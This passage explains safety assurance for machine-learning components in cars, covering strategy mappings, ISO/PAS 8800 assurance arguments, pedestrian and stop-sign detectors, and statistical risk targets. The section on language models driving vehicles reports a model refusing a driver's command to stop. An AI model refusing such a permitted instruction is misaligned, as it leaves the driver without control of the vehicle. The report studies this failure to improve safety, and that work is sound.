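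Three of the five gaps fall under inherently safe design, a strategy that Mohseni and colleagues set aside because they considered inherently safe AI far out of reach. To show that a network is safe by design, engineers would need a specification, an implementation they can understand and a proof that the implementation meets the specification. None of these is available for a large network that works on camera images. Robustness training and monitors don't require them, so a developer can apply both to a network that nobody fully understands and measure the effect on test images.

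This was a practical choice, but it gave up the strategy that engineers usually try first. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) explains that engineers prefer fireproof materials to flammable ones kept cool, because fireproof materials remain safe if the cooling fails. The choice also leaves a gap relative to ISO 26262. Salay and Czarnecki divide the standard's methods into those that prevent faults, those that find and repair them, and those that help a system tolerate them. They regard verification and testing, which find and repair faults, as the core of safety assurance. In the mapping, verification belongs to the strategy that Mohseni and colleagues set aside. Robustness training may prevent some faults and monitors may help the car tolerate others, but neither replaces checking the finished network against its requirements.

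Inherently safe design also seems more distant than it needs to be, because the 2021 survey defines it more strictly than Hansson's older definition does. In the survey, a model is inherently safe if it is free of errors in its intended domain, or if engineers can verify that it is. Hansson's definition only requires excluding a particular hazard. For example, filling an airship with helium rules out a gas fire, even though the airship can still crash. Under this definition, carmakers can use a programmed obstacle detector where it is good enough, lower the vehicle's speed so that a collision does less harm, or run the vehicle in a lane closed to pedestrians. The mapping includes none of these options because it lists only machine-learning techniques, but the survey separately recommends limiting what learned components are allowed to do.

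### What changed between versions

The survey covers more than 250 papers in its first version and about 300 after its revision in 2022. It is no longer limited to cars, and it has three strategies instead of four: inherently safe design, enhancing performance and robustness, and run-time error detection. Several measures changed category between 2016 and 2021:

| Measure | Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) | Mohseni and colleagues (2020) | Survey (2021) |
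|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a finished network | Does not count as inherently safe design | Inherently safe design | Inherently safe design |
| Excluding inputs with no causal link to the outcome | Inherently safe design | Not listed | Not listed |
| Simulating dangerous events | Procedural safeguard | Not listed | Inherently safe design |
| Defending against adversarial attacks | Not listed | A security matter, outside the mapping | Robustness and run-time error detection |
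| Interface design | Procedural safeguard | Future work | Discussed outside the mapping |

The most important of these changes is how explanations are classified. Varshney and Alemzadeh excluded explanations of a finished network from inherently safe design because an explanation is not the rule the network uses. IBM's resignation rules are the model itself, whereas a coloured overlay that marks the important parts of a camera image is a separate calculation about the network and can be wrong even when it looks convincing. The later versions put such overlays under inherently safe design, so a developer could claim to use that strategy with a tool the earlier paper had explicitly ruled out.

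The survey also reclassifies simulation. Varshney and Alemzadeh treated it as a procedural safeguard, and recommended simulating rare events, such as a failure of a surgical robot's controls, to find out how the system copes. The survey lists it under the verification and testing of inherently safe models, even though a simulated crash reveals a hazard without removing it.

The survey also renamed two strategies. "Safe fail" became "run-time error detection", which describes only half of the strategy, since a system must also reach a safe state after it detects an error. The survey mentions fail-safe plans but reviews only detection techniques. "Safety margin" became "enhancing performance and robustness". The 2020 paper had already redefined safety margin as the difference between a model's performance in training and on the road.

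Adversarial attacks were the largest addition. An attacker makes changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice but cause a network to misclassify it. In the 2020 paper, Mohseni and colleagues treated this as a security problem, because someone exploits the weakness on purpose, and discussed it only among topics for future work. In the survey, they describe an attack as a distribution shift that someone has deliberately made as harmful as possible, so they list adversarial training under robustness and methods that detect or neutralise attacks under run-time error detection. They still distinguish security from safety, but cover these defences whether or not an attacker is involved.

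Carmakers should be careful with this part of the survey because ISO 21448 doesn't cover cyberattacks. A good result against an attacker is not in itself evidence about the hazards the standard does cover. It would be relevant if the same training also helped with fog or low sun, but the survey reports that techniques for one type of robustness often don't help with another.

### What a filled row can tell an engineer

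Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers often describe the same measure in different words, and mapping techniques to safety strategies in a shared table makes the overlap easier to see. For example, an engineer who asks for a fail-safe mechanism and a researcher who works on "selective prediction", in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure, may not realise that their ideas are related.

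Sorting techniques by strategy can also reveal that a strategy is missing. In the survey, Mohseni and colleagues point out that techniques within a strategy can replace one another, but the strategies cannot. If a team varies its training images in five ways but has no monitor, adding a sixth way will not make up for the missing monitor. They therefore offer their categories as a way to check which strategies a system uses, and they recommend using several.

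However, the mapping is weak evidence of safety because it classifies techniques by what researchers designed them to do, whether or not they succeed. Some of the listed defences against attacks had already failed against stronger attacks when the survey appeared. The number of papers listed under a topic reflects how much researchers have published on it. The survey's summary table lists about 50 papers under inherently safe design, which the survey calls an open problem, and about as many under run-time error detection. Explanations of single predictions have ten entries, while specifying the environment, the topic closest to defining an operational design domain, has one.

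The mapping also doesn't show how much risk each technique removes. Varshney's definition of safety requires a reduction in the risk and uncertainty of harm, but most of the results in the survey concern prediction errors on test images. Mohseni and colleagues distinguish safety, which belongs to a whole system, from dependability, which belongs to a unit such as a network, but they use "safety" for unit-level measures. A car can hit someone even when its network is dependable, as SMIRK's two simulated collisions illustrate.

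Another weakness is that the four categories Varshney adopted have no heading for multiple independent barriers, which Hansson lists as a separate principle of safe design. The *Titanic* had a hull divided into watertight compartments, and because people trusted this barrier, the ship carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. A carmaker could make the same mistake by trusting an accurate network and leaving out the monitor. Even if the car has both, the monitor may not be independent, because if it learned from the same images as the network, a scene missing from those images could mislead both. The survey counts overlap between techniques as an advantage, since one training method can improve both the network and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. This may save money and raise average performance, but it also gives the two a common cause of failure.

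### Turning categories into tests

Valentin (2022) tried to make the categories more demanding in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, an ETH Zürich master's thesis that appeared online in 2024. The thesis concentrates on two of the survey's categories, inherently safe design and run-time error detection, and leaves robustness aside. For many of its requirements, it supplies a short program that a certifier could run.

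Valentin's example comes from aviation. A network uses images of the runway from a camera on an aircraft to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how far it has turned. The network has to work for offsets of up to 10 metres and 15 degrees, and reject images beyond that range. For inherently safe design, it must represent the two quantities separately from each other and from incidental features, such as the time of day. One test checks that only one internal variable predicts the sideways offset. Another withholds some combinations of features during training to find out how the network handles them later. Because a network can fail these tests, they are more useful to a certifier than a technique's classification in a table.

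The tests depend on strong assumptions. Valentin assumes that the training images cover the full range of the quantities to be predicted, and that these quantities are independent of everything else in the scene. Independence is a reasonable assumption for an aircraft's position on a runway, which is unrelated to the time of day. It is much less reasonable for pedestrians, who are more common near schools and shops than on country roads, and by day than at night. A network that learned these connections would be using real information, but it might be slower to recognise someone in an unusual place. Valentin also assumes that each image has one correct answer, and excludes pictures with two runways side by side. SMIRK's domain nearly meets this condition because it allows at most one pedestrian, but an ordinary street can have several.

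Valentin also compares whole research fields by how applicable they are to real problems and how strong their mathematical guarantees are. This comes closer to measuring the value of a technique than the survey does, but the ratings are one person's informal estimates.

### The pedestrian detector under the four strategies

SMIRK has examples of every strategy. Because the radar stage comes first, a false detection by the camera on an empty road cannot trigger the brakes. This is inherently safe design in Hansson's sense, at least for the camera. The varied walking courses in the training images should provide some safety margin for unusual positions, though not for fog, which is outside the operational design domain. The image check and the rule that rejects pedestrians detected in midair are safe-fail measures, since they filter out detections that SMIRK should not trust. The attentive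 driver and the developers' warning against using SMIRK in a real vehicle are procedural safeguards.

Someone using the mapping as a checklist would find no empty category. The picture changes if we sort the same measures by hazard:

| Measure | Ghost braking | Missed pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Radar stage | Prevents braking when only the camera reports something | Adds a miss if the radar overlooks the person |
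| Image check and rules | Prevent braking on strange images and absurd detections | Add a miss if they reject a real person |
| Varied training images | May help | May help |
| Attentive driver | Has practically no chance to intervene | Can still brake |

The radar stage, the image check and the rules can only prevent braking. They protect people in the car and behind it from a sudden stop, but each also adds a way for SMIRK to miss a pedestrian. The label "safe fail" is therefore accurate only for ghost braking. When the image check rejects a picture of a real person, SMIRK does not brake, which is safe only if the driver is watching.

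This design is defensible when there is a driver, because ghost braking has the stricter ASIL in the earlier example. If the driver is removed, the only remaining protection against a missed pedestrian is the network's accuracy and whatever margin its training provides, yet the entries under the three technical strategies would not change. To protect the pedestrian, the developers could add a second detector that can brake on its own, but it would also be another source of ghost braking.

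## Arguing the safety of each product under ISO/PAS 8800

A second pedestrian detector that can brake on its own might make a driverless shuttle safer but an ordinary car more dangerous. The effect depends on whether a driver is watching and how often the detector is wrong, so no general list of methods can determine whether it makes a particular vehicle safer. Some engineers conclude that each project has to argue that its own product is safe, because AI methods vary too much and change too fast for a standard to prescribe them.

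ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, concentrates on principles for building an assurance argument for each project. In the introduction, ISO concedes that it is "not possible" to set detailed process or product requirements that would bring the residual risk down to an acceptable level, because the applications are too varied and the state of the art is moving too quickly.

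ISO/PAS 8800 applies to all safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles except mopeds. This includes systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. Hazard analysis is still covered by the older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so SMIRK's developers would still use those to identify missed pedestrians and ghost braking. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on machine learning in general, and ISO states that it does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

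*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a 2022 workshop report, lists the parts of a safety argument: a top-level claim, the reasoning that connects it to smaller claims, the evidence for those smaller claims, and explicit assumptions. A manufacturer can build its argument on its suppliers' arguments, so a company that sells pedestrian detectors could deliver an argument with each detector.

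This flexibility makes compliance a matter of judgement, as does the proposal by Salay and colleagues to specify techniques by their intent. The assessor has to decide whether the team had good reasons for its choice of methods.

The older standards still apply to much of the system. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, explain that a trained model falls under ISO/PAS 8800, while ordinary code stays under ISO 26262 even if it prepares the model's inputs. SMIRK's two networks would therefore come under ISO/PAS 8800, and its time-to-collision program and rules against absurd detections would stay under ISO 26262.

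### From root cause to hazard

ISO uses a causal model to connect weaknesses in an AI system to dangerous behaviour on the road. UL, a testing and certification company, gives the example of an animal on the road, which may expose a gap in the specification and so contribute to a collision.

SMIRK's restriction to upright pedestrians gives a similar chain:

1. **Root cause:** the requirements leave out people lying on the road, so the developers do not collect images of them.
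2. **Triggering condition:** the car approaches someone who has fallen.
3. **Output insufficiency:** the network draws no box around the person.
4. **Hazard:** the car does not brake.

According to Skoglund and colleagues, the same missed detection could stem from the safety requirements, the data or the design of the model. If the requirements did mention people lying down but the training set contained only a handful of them, the developers would need more images of them. If there were already plenty of images, they might need a different network. Counting misses doesn't show which of these is the cause, so the developers have to trace each serious failure to its source.

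### The life cycle

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the specification to a network that detects stop signs. Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote it for the British standards body BSI and a government centre for self-driving vehicles. The first four rows of the table below follow Hawkins's account of the requirements, and the last two follow the summary by Abbaspour and colleagues.

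| Step | Main requirements | Example for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety requirements | Trace each one to a safety requirement from the vehicle level, an assumption, a critical scenario or a possible cause of failure | Detecting people within 80 metres serves the goal of braking before a collision |
| Choice of measures | Justify the type of AI and argue that the combination of measures is effective | Explain why the image check and the rules are enough |
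| Data | Trace data requirements to AI safety requirements and analyse the data for gaps | Check whether the images include enough children |
| Verification and validation | Test the component alone and in the complete system, with pass/fail criteria | Count misses, then test the braking |
| Safety analysis | Find errors and their causes, then prevent or limit them | Find out why the network missed the child so often beyond 80 metres |
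| Measures in operation | Monitor the system, respond to unacceptable risks and re-approve any modified version | Look for ghost braking in customers' cars |

Much of the testing is familiar because developers derive test cases with methods from Part 6 of ISO 26262, such as boundary value analysis and error guessing.

The steps also form a loop. If a network cannot meet a requirement, or meets it for only some inputs, its developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the surrounding system. Those engineers can then restrict the operating conditions, add a different kind of sensor or build in redundancy. Salay and Czarnecki had read ISO 26262 as treating every failed test as serious, whereas this loop gives developers a way to deal with failures that they cannot remove by training.

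Re-approval could be the most expensive requirement for a company that updates its software often. Ullrich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a network for a new task changes its weights, which invalidates earlier proofs and tests of its behaviour. So the developers in Hawkins's example, who start with a network from an autonomous truck, save on training but cannot reuse the truck's safety evidence.

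### One branch of an argument

In Hawkins's example, an analysis of the whole vehicle sets a limit on missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. The engineers then turn this limit into a per-image requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of frames with one within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and cap the error in the sign's position at 1.2 metres.

The developers then replace all three with a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a standard combined measure of how well the network finds objects, avoids false detections and places the boxes. The network must reach this score in various levels of rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.

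Each of these steps needs its own justification. A network with very few false detections might score 0.90 and still miss too many signs. Hawkins says developers must show why the chosen score satisfies the original requirements, but doesn't give the calculation.

The data requirement is also hard to meet. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. If every combination can occur with each of the data set's 43 types of sign, there are 74,304 cases to cover and only about 52,000 images. Hawkins adds synthetic images where real ones are scarce, so the argument then depends on how realistic those images are.

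The fog test used artificial haze, and the chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins wants the network to be no worse in fog than a competent human driver. To support the claim that it is, the developers would also have to measure how well people recognise signs in equally thick fog.

Borg and colleagues published a safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian network in 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. A simplified branch, with Hawkins's 95% borrowed for illustration, could look like this:

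| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim about the vehicle | Missed pedestrians do not create an unreasonable risk within the operational design domain |
| Claim about the network | It detects the pedestrian in at least 95% of images within 80 metres |
| Claim about the data | The test images represent the people and surroundings in that domain, and the network did not train on them |
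| Evidence | In the independent test, the network missed 210 of 158,066 pedestrians, a detection rate of 99.87% |
| Assumptions | Simulated images resemble real ones, and misses do not cluster on particular people |

The detection rate is far above 95%, but the claim about the data is much weaker. Each of the 158,066 images shows one of only three figures, so they are poor evidence of how the network would handle a fourth. They also come from a simulator, and no evidence from a real camera supports the assumption that this makes no difference. This branch of the argument therefore holds at most inside the simulator.

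The assumption about clustering matters because the requirement limits the share of images missed, while the hazard is failing to detect a person. Suppose a network misses exactly 5% of images. If the misses are independent, it will miss all five images in a sequence of five about once in 3.2 million sequences. But if it misses the same people every time, it could fail to detect one person in twenty and still meet the requirement. SMIRK's additional limit on misses within five consecutive images reduces this problem.

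For such weak points, the model argument in Annex B of the August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes "assurance claim points", where developers give reasons to trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. An assessor of the SMIRK branch would look for such a claim point at the assumption about simulated images. The 95% target would also need support, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 takes such targets as given.

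### What the annexes add to the earlier lists

The specification's eight annexes are informative, so developers don't have to follow them. Annex C analyses the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, much as Salay and colleagues did in 2017. In the draft, it covers Part 4 of that standard (system development) and Part 6 (software). ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to other standards, so it doesn't include the broader definition of hazard that Salay and colleagues wanted. Annex F deals with how to identify software units within a neural network, a question that participants in the Swedish workshops couldn't answer.

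Annex G lists measures for making AI systems safer, and it overlaps heavily with the 2020 mapping by Mohseni and colleagues:

| Technique in the 2020 mapping | Related heading in the draft of Annex G |
|---|---|
| Formal specification, formal verification | None |
| Explanations of the network | Attention or saliency maps; interpretable latent features |
| Training for new surroundings | Distributional shift; transfer learning |
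| Training against noise and weather | Robust learning; augmentation of data |
| Uncertainty estimates | Confidence calibration and uncertainty quantification |
| Detection of out-of-distribution inputs | Out-of-distribution data and its mitigation |
| Not listed | Architectural redundancy; differences between the development computer and the one in the car |

Architectural redundancy fills an important gap, since the four strategies had no category for multiple independent barriers. Mohseni and colleagues placed explanations under inherently safe design, while the draft's Annex G lists saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the output, among "training safety measures". A developer who follows the annex would use the maps to improve a network and would have less reason to present them as proof that its design is safe.

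However, a technique's inclusion in Annex G is no better evidence than its inclusion in the mapping. Under the requirements that Hawkins lists, developers must argue that their own combination of measures is effective, and citing the annex does not replace that argument.

### Applications to a battery and to hands-off driving

Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish research institute RISE applied ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to software that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. A wrong estimate can lead to overcharging, overheating and, in extreme cases, fire. They were most concerned about underestimates, which they associated with gas escaping from the battery into the passenger compartment.

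Their design puts the network inside a "safety cage". A simpler monitor without AI checks the battery's voltage and temperature, and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. Developers can then assign the strictest requirements to the monitor and develop it under ISO 26262. This works fully only if the monitor can intervene for every way the network might fail. Otherwise, some of the safety requirements still apply to the network.

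They tested a network that other researchers had trained to estimate charge from voltage, current and temperature. They forced one bit of these inputs at a time to stay at 0 or 1 and compared the resulting estimates with those from undamaged inputs. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors. When bits were stuck at 0, the temperature data was distorted most, but temperature faults changed the estimates least, which an engineer could not have predicted from the inputs alone.

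The experiment is useful evidence of how sensitive the network is, but it supports only a small part of a safety argument:

- Skoglund and colleagues did not test the monitor, although the design depends on it.
- They had identified three AI-related concerns and investigated one.
- The training data came from six discharge cycles, while overcharging happens when a battery is charging.
- Both of their error measures ignore whether an estimate is too high or too low, so the results do not show how often a fault causes the dangerous underestimates.

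A stuck bit is also a malfunction of the kind ISO 26262 already covers. Concerns specific to machine learning, such as whether the training data remain valid as conditions change, would need other experiments.

Abbaspour and colleagues worked on an earlier stage of the life cycle. Their hands-off driving example uses low-level perception software to recognise suitable motorways. They derived nine AI safety requirements from one requirement in their ISO 21448 analysis, that the system use diverse sensing to make sure the car is inside its operational design domain. For instance, a five-metre error in the satellite position must reduce accuracy by less than 1%, and accuracy must differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas. The software must also request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if its confidence drops below 0.80.

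These requirements are specific enough to test, which makes them an improvement on "use diverse sensing". But Abbaspour and colleagues present them as a proof of concept and do not derive the thresholds from a risk calculation. They assume for the example that the residual risk is too high, and report no tests of a detector.

The numbers in the requirements need more work. One requirement sets a minimum accuracy of 99% and allows no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another requires the software to calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, or 180,000 times in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors in that time, while the other limit allows only one. The two limits are compatible only if the stricter one takes precedence or if a long run of wrong scores counts as a single error.

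Abbaspour and colleagues describe how to correct such figures. Developers would test the software in many scenarios, estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk were too high, they would tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. Without those tests, the argument has claims and reasoning but no evidence.

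### Language models in the driver's seat

ISO/PAS 8800 is even harder to apply to large language models because carmakers usually buy them from an AI company. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, examines the use of these models to control a vehicle. It focuses particularly on value alignment, which the specification defines as behaviour that fits human values and what people intend the system to do.

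Feakins and colleagues found that ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to the subject. It suggests adversarial testing, an ethical framework, value specification, reward modelling and robustness testing. They interpret value specification as written instructions to the model, but nobody has shown that such instructions are reliable enough for a safety-critical task. The company that built the model mostly controls reward modelling, which trains the model on judgements of its answers.

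Talk2Drive is an open-source system that turns a spoken command into a script for the vehicle. Four models were tested in it, each with 30 commands. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the fastest, averaging 1.8 seconds from speech to action, during which a car at 70 km/h travels about 36 metres. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds. When a driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a refusal.

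The four models chose the same script as a simple keyword program for 57% to 70% of the commands. This agreement does not measure accuracy, because the keyword program was sometimes wrong, as when it responded to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left. Feakins and colleagues say that 30 commands are enough to show that dangerous failures occur but not how often, and results for particular models go out of date quickly.

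The refusal to stop may not show a need for more guidance on values, since an ordinary safety requirement that the car obey a command to stop would have covered it, and a test would have revealed the failure. The lack of access to training is harder to overcome. Hawkins lists requirements for developers to trace data requirements to safety requirements and analyse the data for gaps, but a carmaker that buys a closed model has no control over its training data and usually cannot inspect them. Feakins and colleagues therefore attach more importance to choosing the right model and monitoring it in use, but their safety argument is incomplete because it is unclear how the monitor would work.

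### Standards under revision

All the standards involved are changing. ISO first planned to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a two-part specification but now lists both projects as abandoned. In October 2026 it registered two parts of a full International Standard instead.

| Document | Stage |
|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | In force; marked for revision in February 2026 |
| ISO 8800-1, definitions and concepts | Registered on 7 October 2026 |
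| ISO 8800-2, general requirements | Registered on 7 October 2026 |
| ISO/TR 25016, use cases for ISO/PAS 8800 | Project began on 2 June 2026 |
| ISO 26262, next edition | Second working draft of Part 1; comments closed on 3 March 2026 |
| ISO 21448, next edition | Working draft; study began on 3 July 2026 |
| ISO/TS 5083, automated driving systems | Published in April 2025; marked for revision in December 2025 |

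ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will set the vocabulary for the series. According to the scope of Part 2, its general requirements will not depend on the type of AI, and later parts can refine them for specific methods such as machine learning. Those refinements could eventually supply some of the detail that ISO considered impossible to prescribe in 2024. The worked examples may come sooner, in a planned report that DIN, the German standards body, lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

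For self-driving cars, Annex B of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to the whole driving system. The draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* still covers only hazards caused by malfunctions, and the draft of the next ISO 21448 still excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262. Developers of a learned component will therefore still have to combine evidence from several standards in one argument.

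## Setting statistical targets for the whole driving function

If a safety argument requires a detector to find pedestrians in 95% of images, an assessor may ask why 95% is enough. Some engineers answer this by limiting how often the whole vehicle may injure someone and dividing that limit among the situations and parts that could cause an injury. They use statistics to show that each part stays within its share. The calculation is much the same whether a part uses machine learning or hand-written code.

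### Dividing the risk

BMW used this approach for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a Level 3 system like this one, the driver may look away but must take over on request. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Moritz Werling of BMW and three colleagues explain the method with simplified numbers.

The first step is to define the product and set a limit on its risk. BMW's limit is a positive risk balance, which means that the system must injure people less often than human drivers do in the same conditions. If λ is the number of injury events per hour and k is a safety factor above 1, the requirement for each level of severity is:

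k · λ(system) < λ(human)

In the example, a billion hours of human driving lead to 750 slight injuries, 140 severe ones and 10 deaths. The system must therefore cause fewer than 1.5 severe or fatal injuries per 10 million hours.

The engineers then list hazardous situations and estimate the risk from each:

injuries per hour = situations per hour × P(wrong reaction) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Each situation gets part of the total budget. If its risk is too high, the engineers can change the product or write a safety requirement. Werling and colleagues illustrate the options with three situations:

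- A tree falls between the car and the one ahead about six times in a billion hours. Even if the car never reacts and a tenth of the crashes cause severe injuries, the risk is small enough to accept.
- Automatic lane changes would need a lower failure rate than the planned sensors seem able to achieve, so the engineers advise against the feature.
- Once in 50 hours, the car ahead steers around a stopped vehicle that is partly blocking the lane. Without a reaction, the car will hit it, and a tenth of these collisions are fatal. With a budget of one death per billion hours, the system may fail in only one of every two million encounters.

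For the blocked lane, the engineers design a system with redundant sensors and define what is uncertain about each part, such as the distance at which a sensor detects an obstacle. They build these parts under the existing standards. They exclude programming mistakes from the statistics because there is no broadly accepted statistical measure of software reliability. Finally, they calculate the remaining risk and monitor the cars on the road.

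Werling and colleagues find this division missing from ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that developers have already used the two older standards to turn the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the AI component. The gap is manageable when a driver is watching. In a lane-keeping assistant, a simple limit on steering force prevents violent swerves, and the driver can correct gentle ones. One lapse per 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and a field test can demonstrate that rate. At Level 3, the car cannot rely on the driver to make such corrections, so its perception and control must meet much stricter targets. ISO 21448 suggests deriving those targets from the vehicle's risk limit, but Werling and colleagues find it vague about how.

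### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a test without failures:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The same rule works for hours or miles. To show that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, a developer needs about 300 million failure-free hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 34 years. The lane-keeping assistant, with its limit of one lapse per 1,000 hours, needs only 3,000 hours.

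*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made this problem widely known by concluding that self-driving cars would need millions, if not billions, of test miles to demonstrate their reliability. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts the distance needed to show that they match the human fatality rate at 275 million miles. That figure follows from the 3/n rule and the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*.

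Even a car much safer than the human average could fail this test. A car as safe as the human average has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 22% for a car twice as safe and 74% for one ten times as safe. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

### Shortening the test

Werling and colleagues avoid most of this driving by testing the parts and calculating the risk of the whole. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with a laser) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The engineers estimate each failure probability as (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), so that even the sensor with no misses gets a value above zero. The car fails to brake if two or more sensors miss the same person:

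p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate. Most of this hundredfold difference comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently, which 1,000 encounters are too few to establish. Even if no two sensors missed the same person in those encounters, the 3/n rule would only show that joint misses happen in less than 0.3% of encounters.

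The estimate is also less cautious than the 3/n rule. After a test without failures, it is about 1/n, because it is an average over the plausible failure rates rather than an upper bound. Reaching the same figure with 95% confidence takes about three times as many failure-free trials.

Simulation can replace more of the driving. For the partly blocked lane, engineers use a test track to find which conditions affect the detection distance, and data from customers' cars to estimate how common those conditions are. A computer then draws random combinations of speed, position, detection distance and braking error, and calculates how often someone would get hurt.

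The track tests need careful design because varying one factor at a time can hide an effect. Werling and colleagues show this with data generated from a formula in which the angle of the stopped vehicle matters only at high speed. In their example, a team varies four factors one at a time over 100 runs and finds no clear effect from the angle, because no run combines a changed angle with high speed. The effect appears when the team tests all 16 combinations six times each.

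From 100,000 simulated encounters, they estimated 5.6 ± 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per 100,000 encounters (95% interval). At one encounter every 50 hours, this situation alone would use more than seven times the car's entire risk budget. High speed was the main cause, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show an advantage of a statistical target. The design might have passed a checklist because it had three different sensors, but the calculation showed that it missed the target and helped to find a remedy.

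However, the interval accounts for randomness in the simulation but not for errors in its model. Werling and colleagues therefore compare some simulated cases with the real vehicle. Ullrich and colleagues likewise recommend returning to real roads gradually while improving both the simulation and the driving system.

**Importance sampling** reduces the number of simulated drives needed to estimate crash risk by making dangerous events more common and then correcting the estimate for their added frequency. Suppose another car cuts in closely in one drive out of 10,000, 1% of these cut-ins lead to a crash, and there are no other crashes. The risk is then one crash per million drives, and ordinary sampling would need 50 million drives to produce about 50 crashes. If engineers put a cut-in into half of the drives, they need only 10,000 drives. They then count each crash as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002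 of a crash, which brings the estimate back to one in a million.

This correction works only if the engineers know how common cut-ins are. If cut-ins are twice as common as they think, so are the resulting crashes, and more simulated drives won't reveal the mistake. Simulation also can't measure a danger that nobody has included, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list of hazardous situations.

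### The record of driverless fleets

Since RAND's report, driverless taxis have driven enough to be compared directly with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Waymo also publishes its own comparison, now with data up to June 2026. Both comparisons exclude motorways.

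| Source and outcome | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues: crashes a person would report to police | 50 million | 64 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Teoh and colleagues: nonfatal injury | 50 million | 14 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo: any injury | 271.3 million | about 183 | 82% | about 79–85% |
| Waymo: serious injury or death | 271.3 million | about 3 | 95% | about 85–99% |

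The crash counts and intervals in the last two rows were calculated from Waymo's published crash reductions, and the intervals don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

Waymo's crash rate is hard to compare with that of human drivers, mainly because people don't report every crash, while US rules required Waymo to report even minor contact. Teoh and colleagues read the descriptions of 736 incidents involving several companies and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three quarters. Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, since 31 of the 64 Waymo vehicles in the first row had nobody on board.

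Despite these problems, the two comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's fleet injures people less often than human drivers do on similar city streets. They are much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo has now driven almost RAND's 275 million miles, but Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that this is not yet enough to assess fatal crashes separately. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

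Serious injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. Waymo's human benchmark is 0.21 serious or fatal crashes per million miles, so the 3/n rule requires only about 14 million miles without such a crash. Drawing conclusions about deaths from these crashes requires assuming that a car that prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths.

### Updates, new roads and small groups

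A software update can undermine these statistics, as it can invalidate earlier proofs and tests. Werling and colleagues partly solve this by recording the raw sensor data from their track tests and running each new version on the recordings. This works for testing detection, but a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted if the car had moved differently. Werling and colleagues also recommend restricting access to validation data, because developers may tune their software to the recordings.

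Fleet data can provide a further check after the update. According to Clubic, Waymo added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that quarterly mileage and its current crash rate, the fleet would have about one serious crash every two quarters. If an update tripled that rate, there would still be about a 50% chance of at most one serious crash in the next quarter. If crashes with any injury also tripled, they would rise from about 33 to 100 a quarter, which Waymo would be very unlikely to miss. More common outcomes can therefore give an early warning, provided that the update affects them too. Waymo assesses each release beforehand through its safety framework, rather than relying on crash statistics to approve it.

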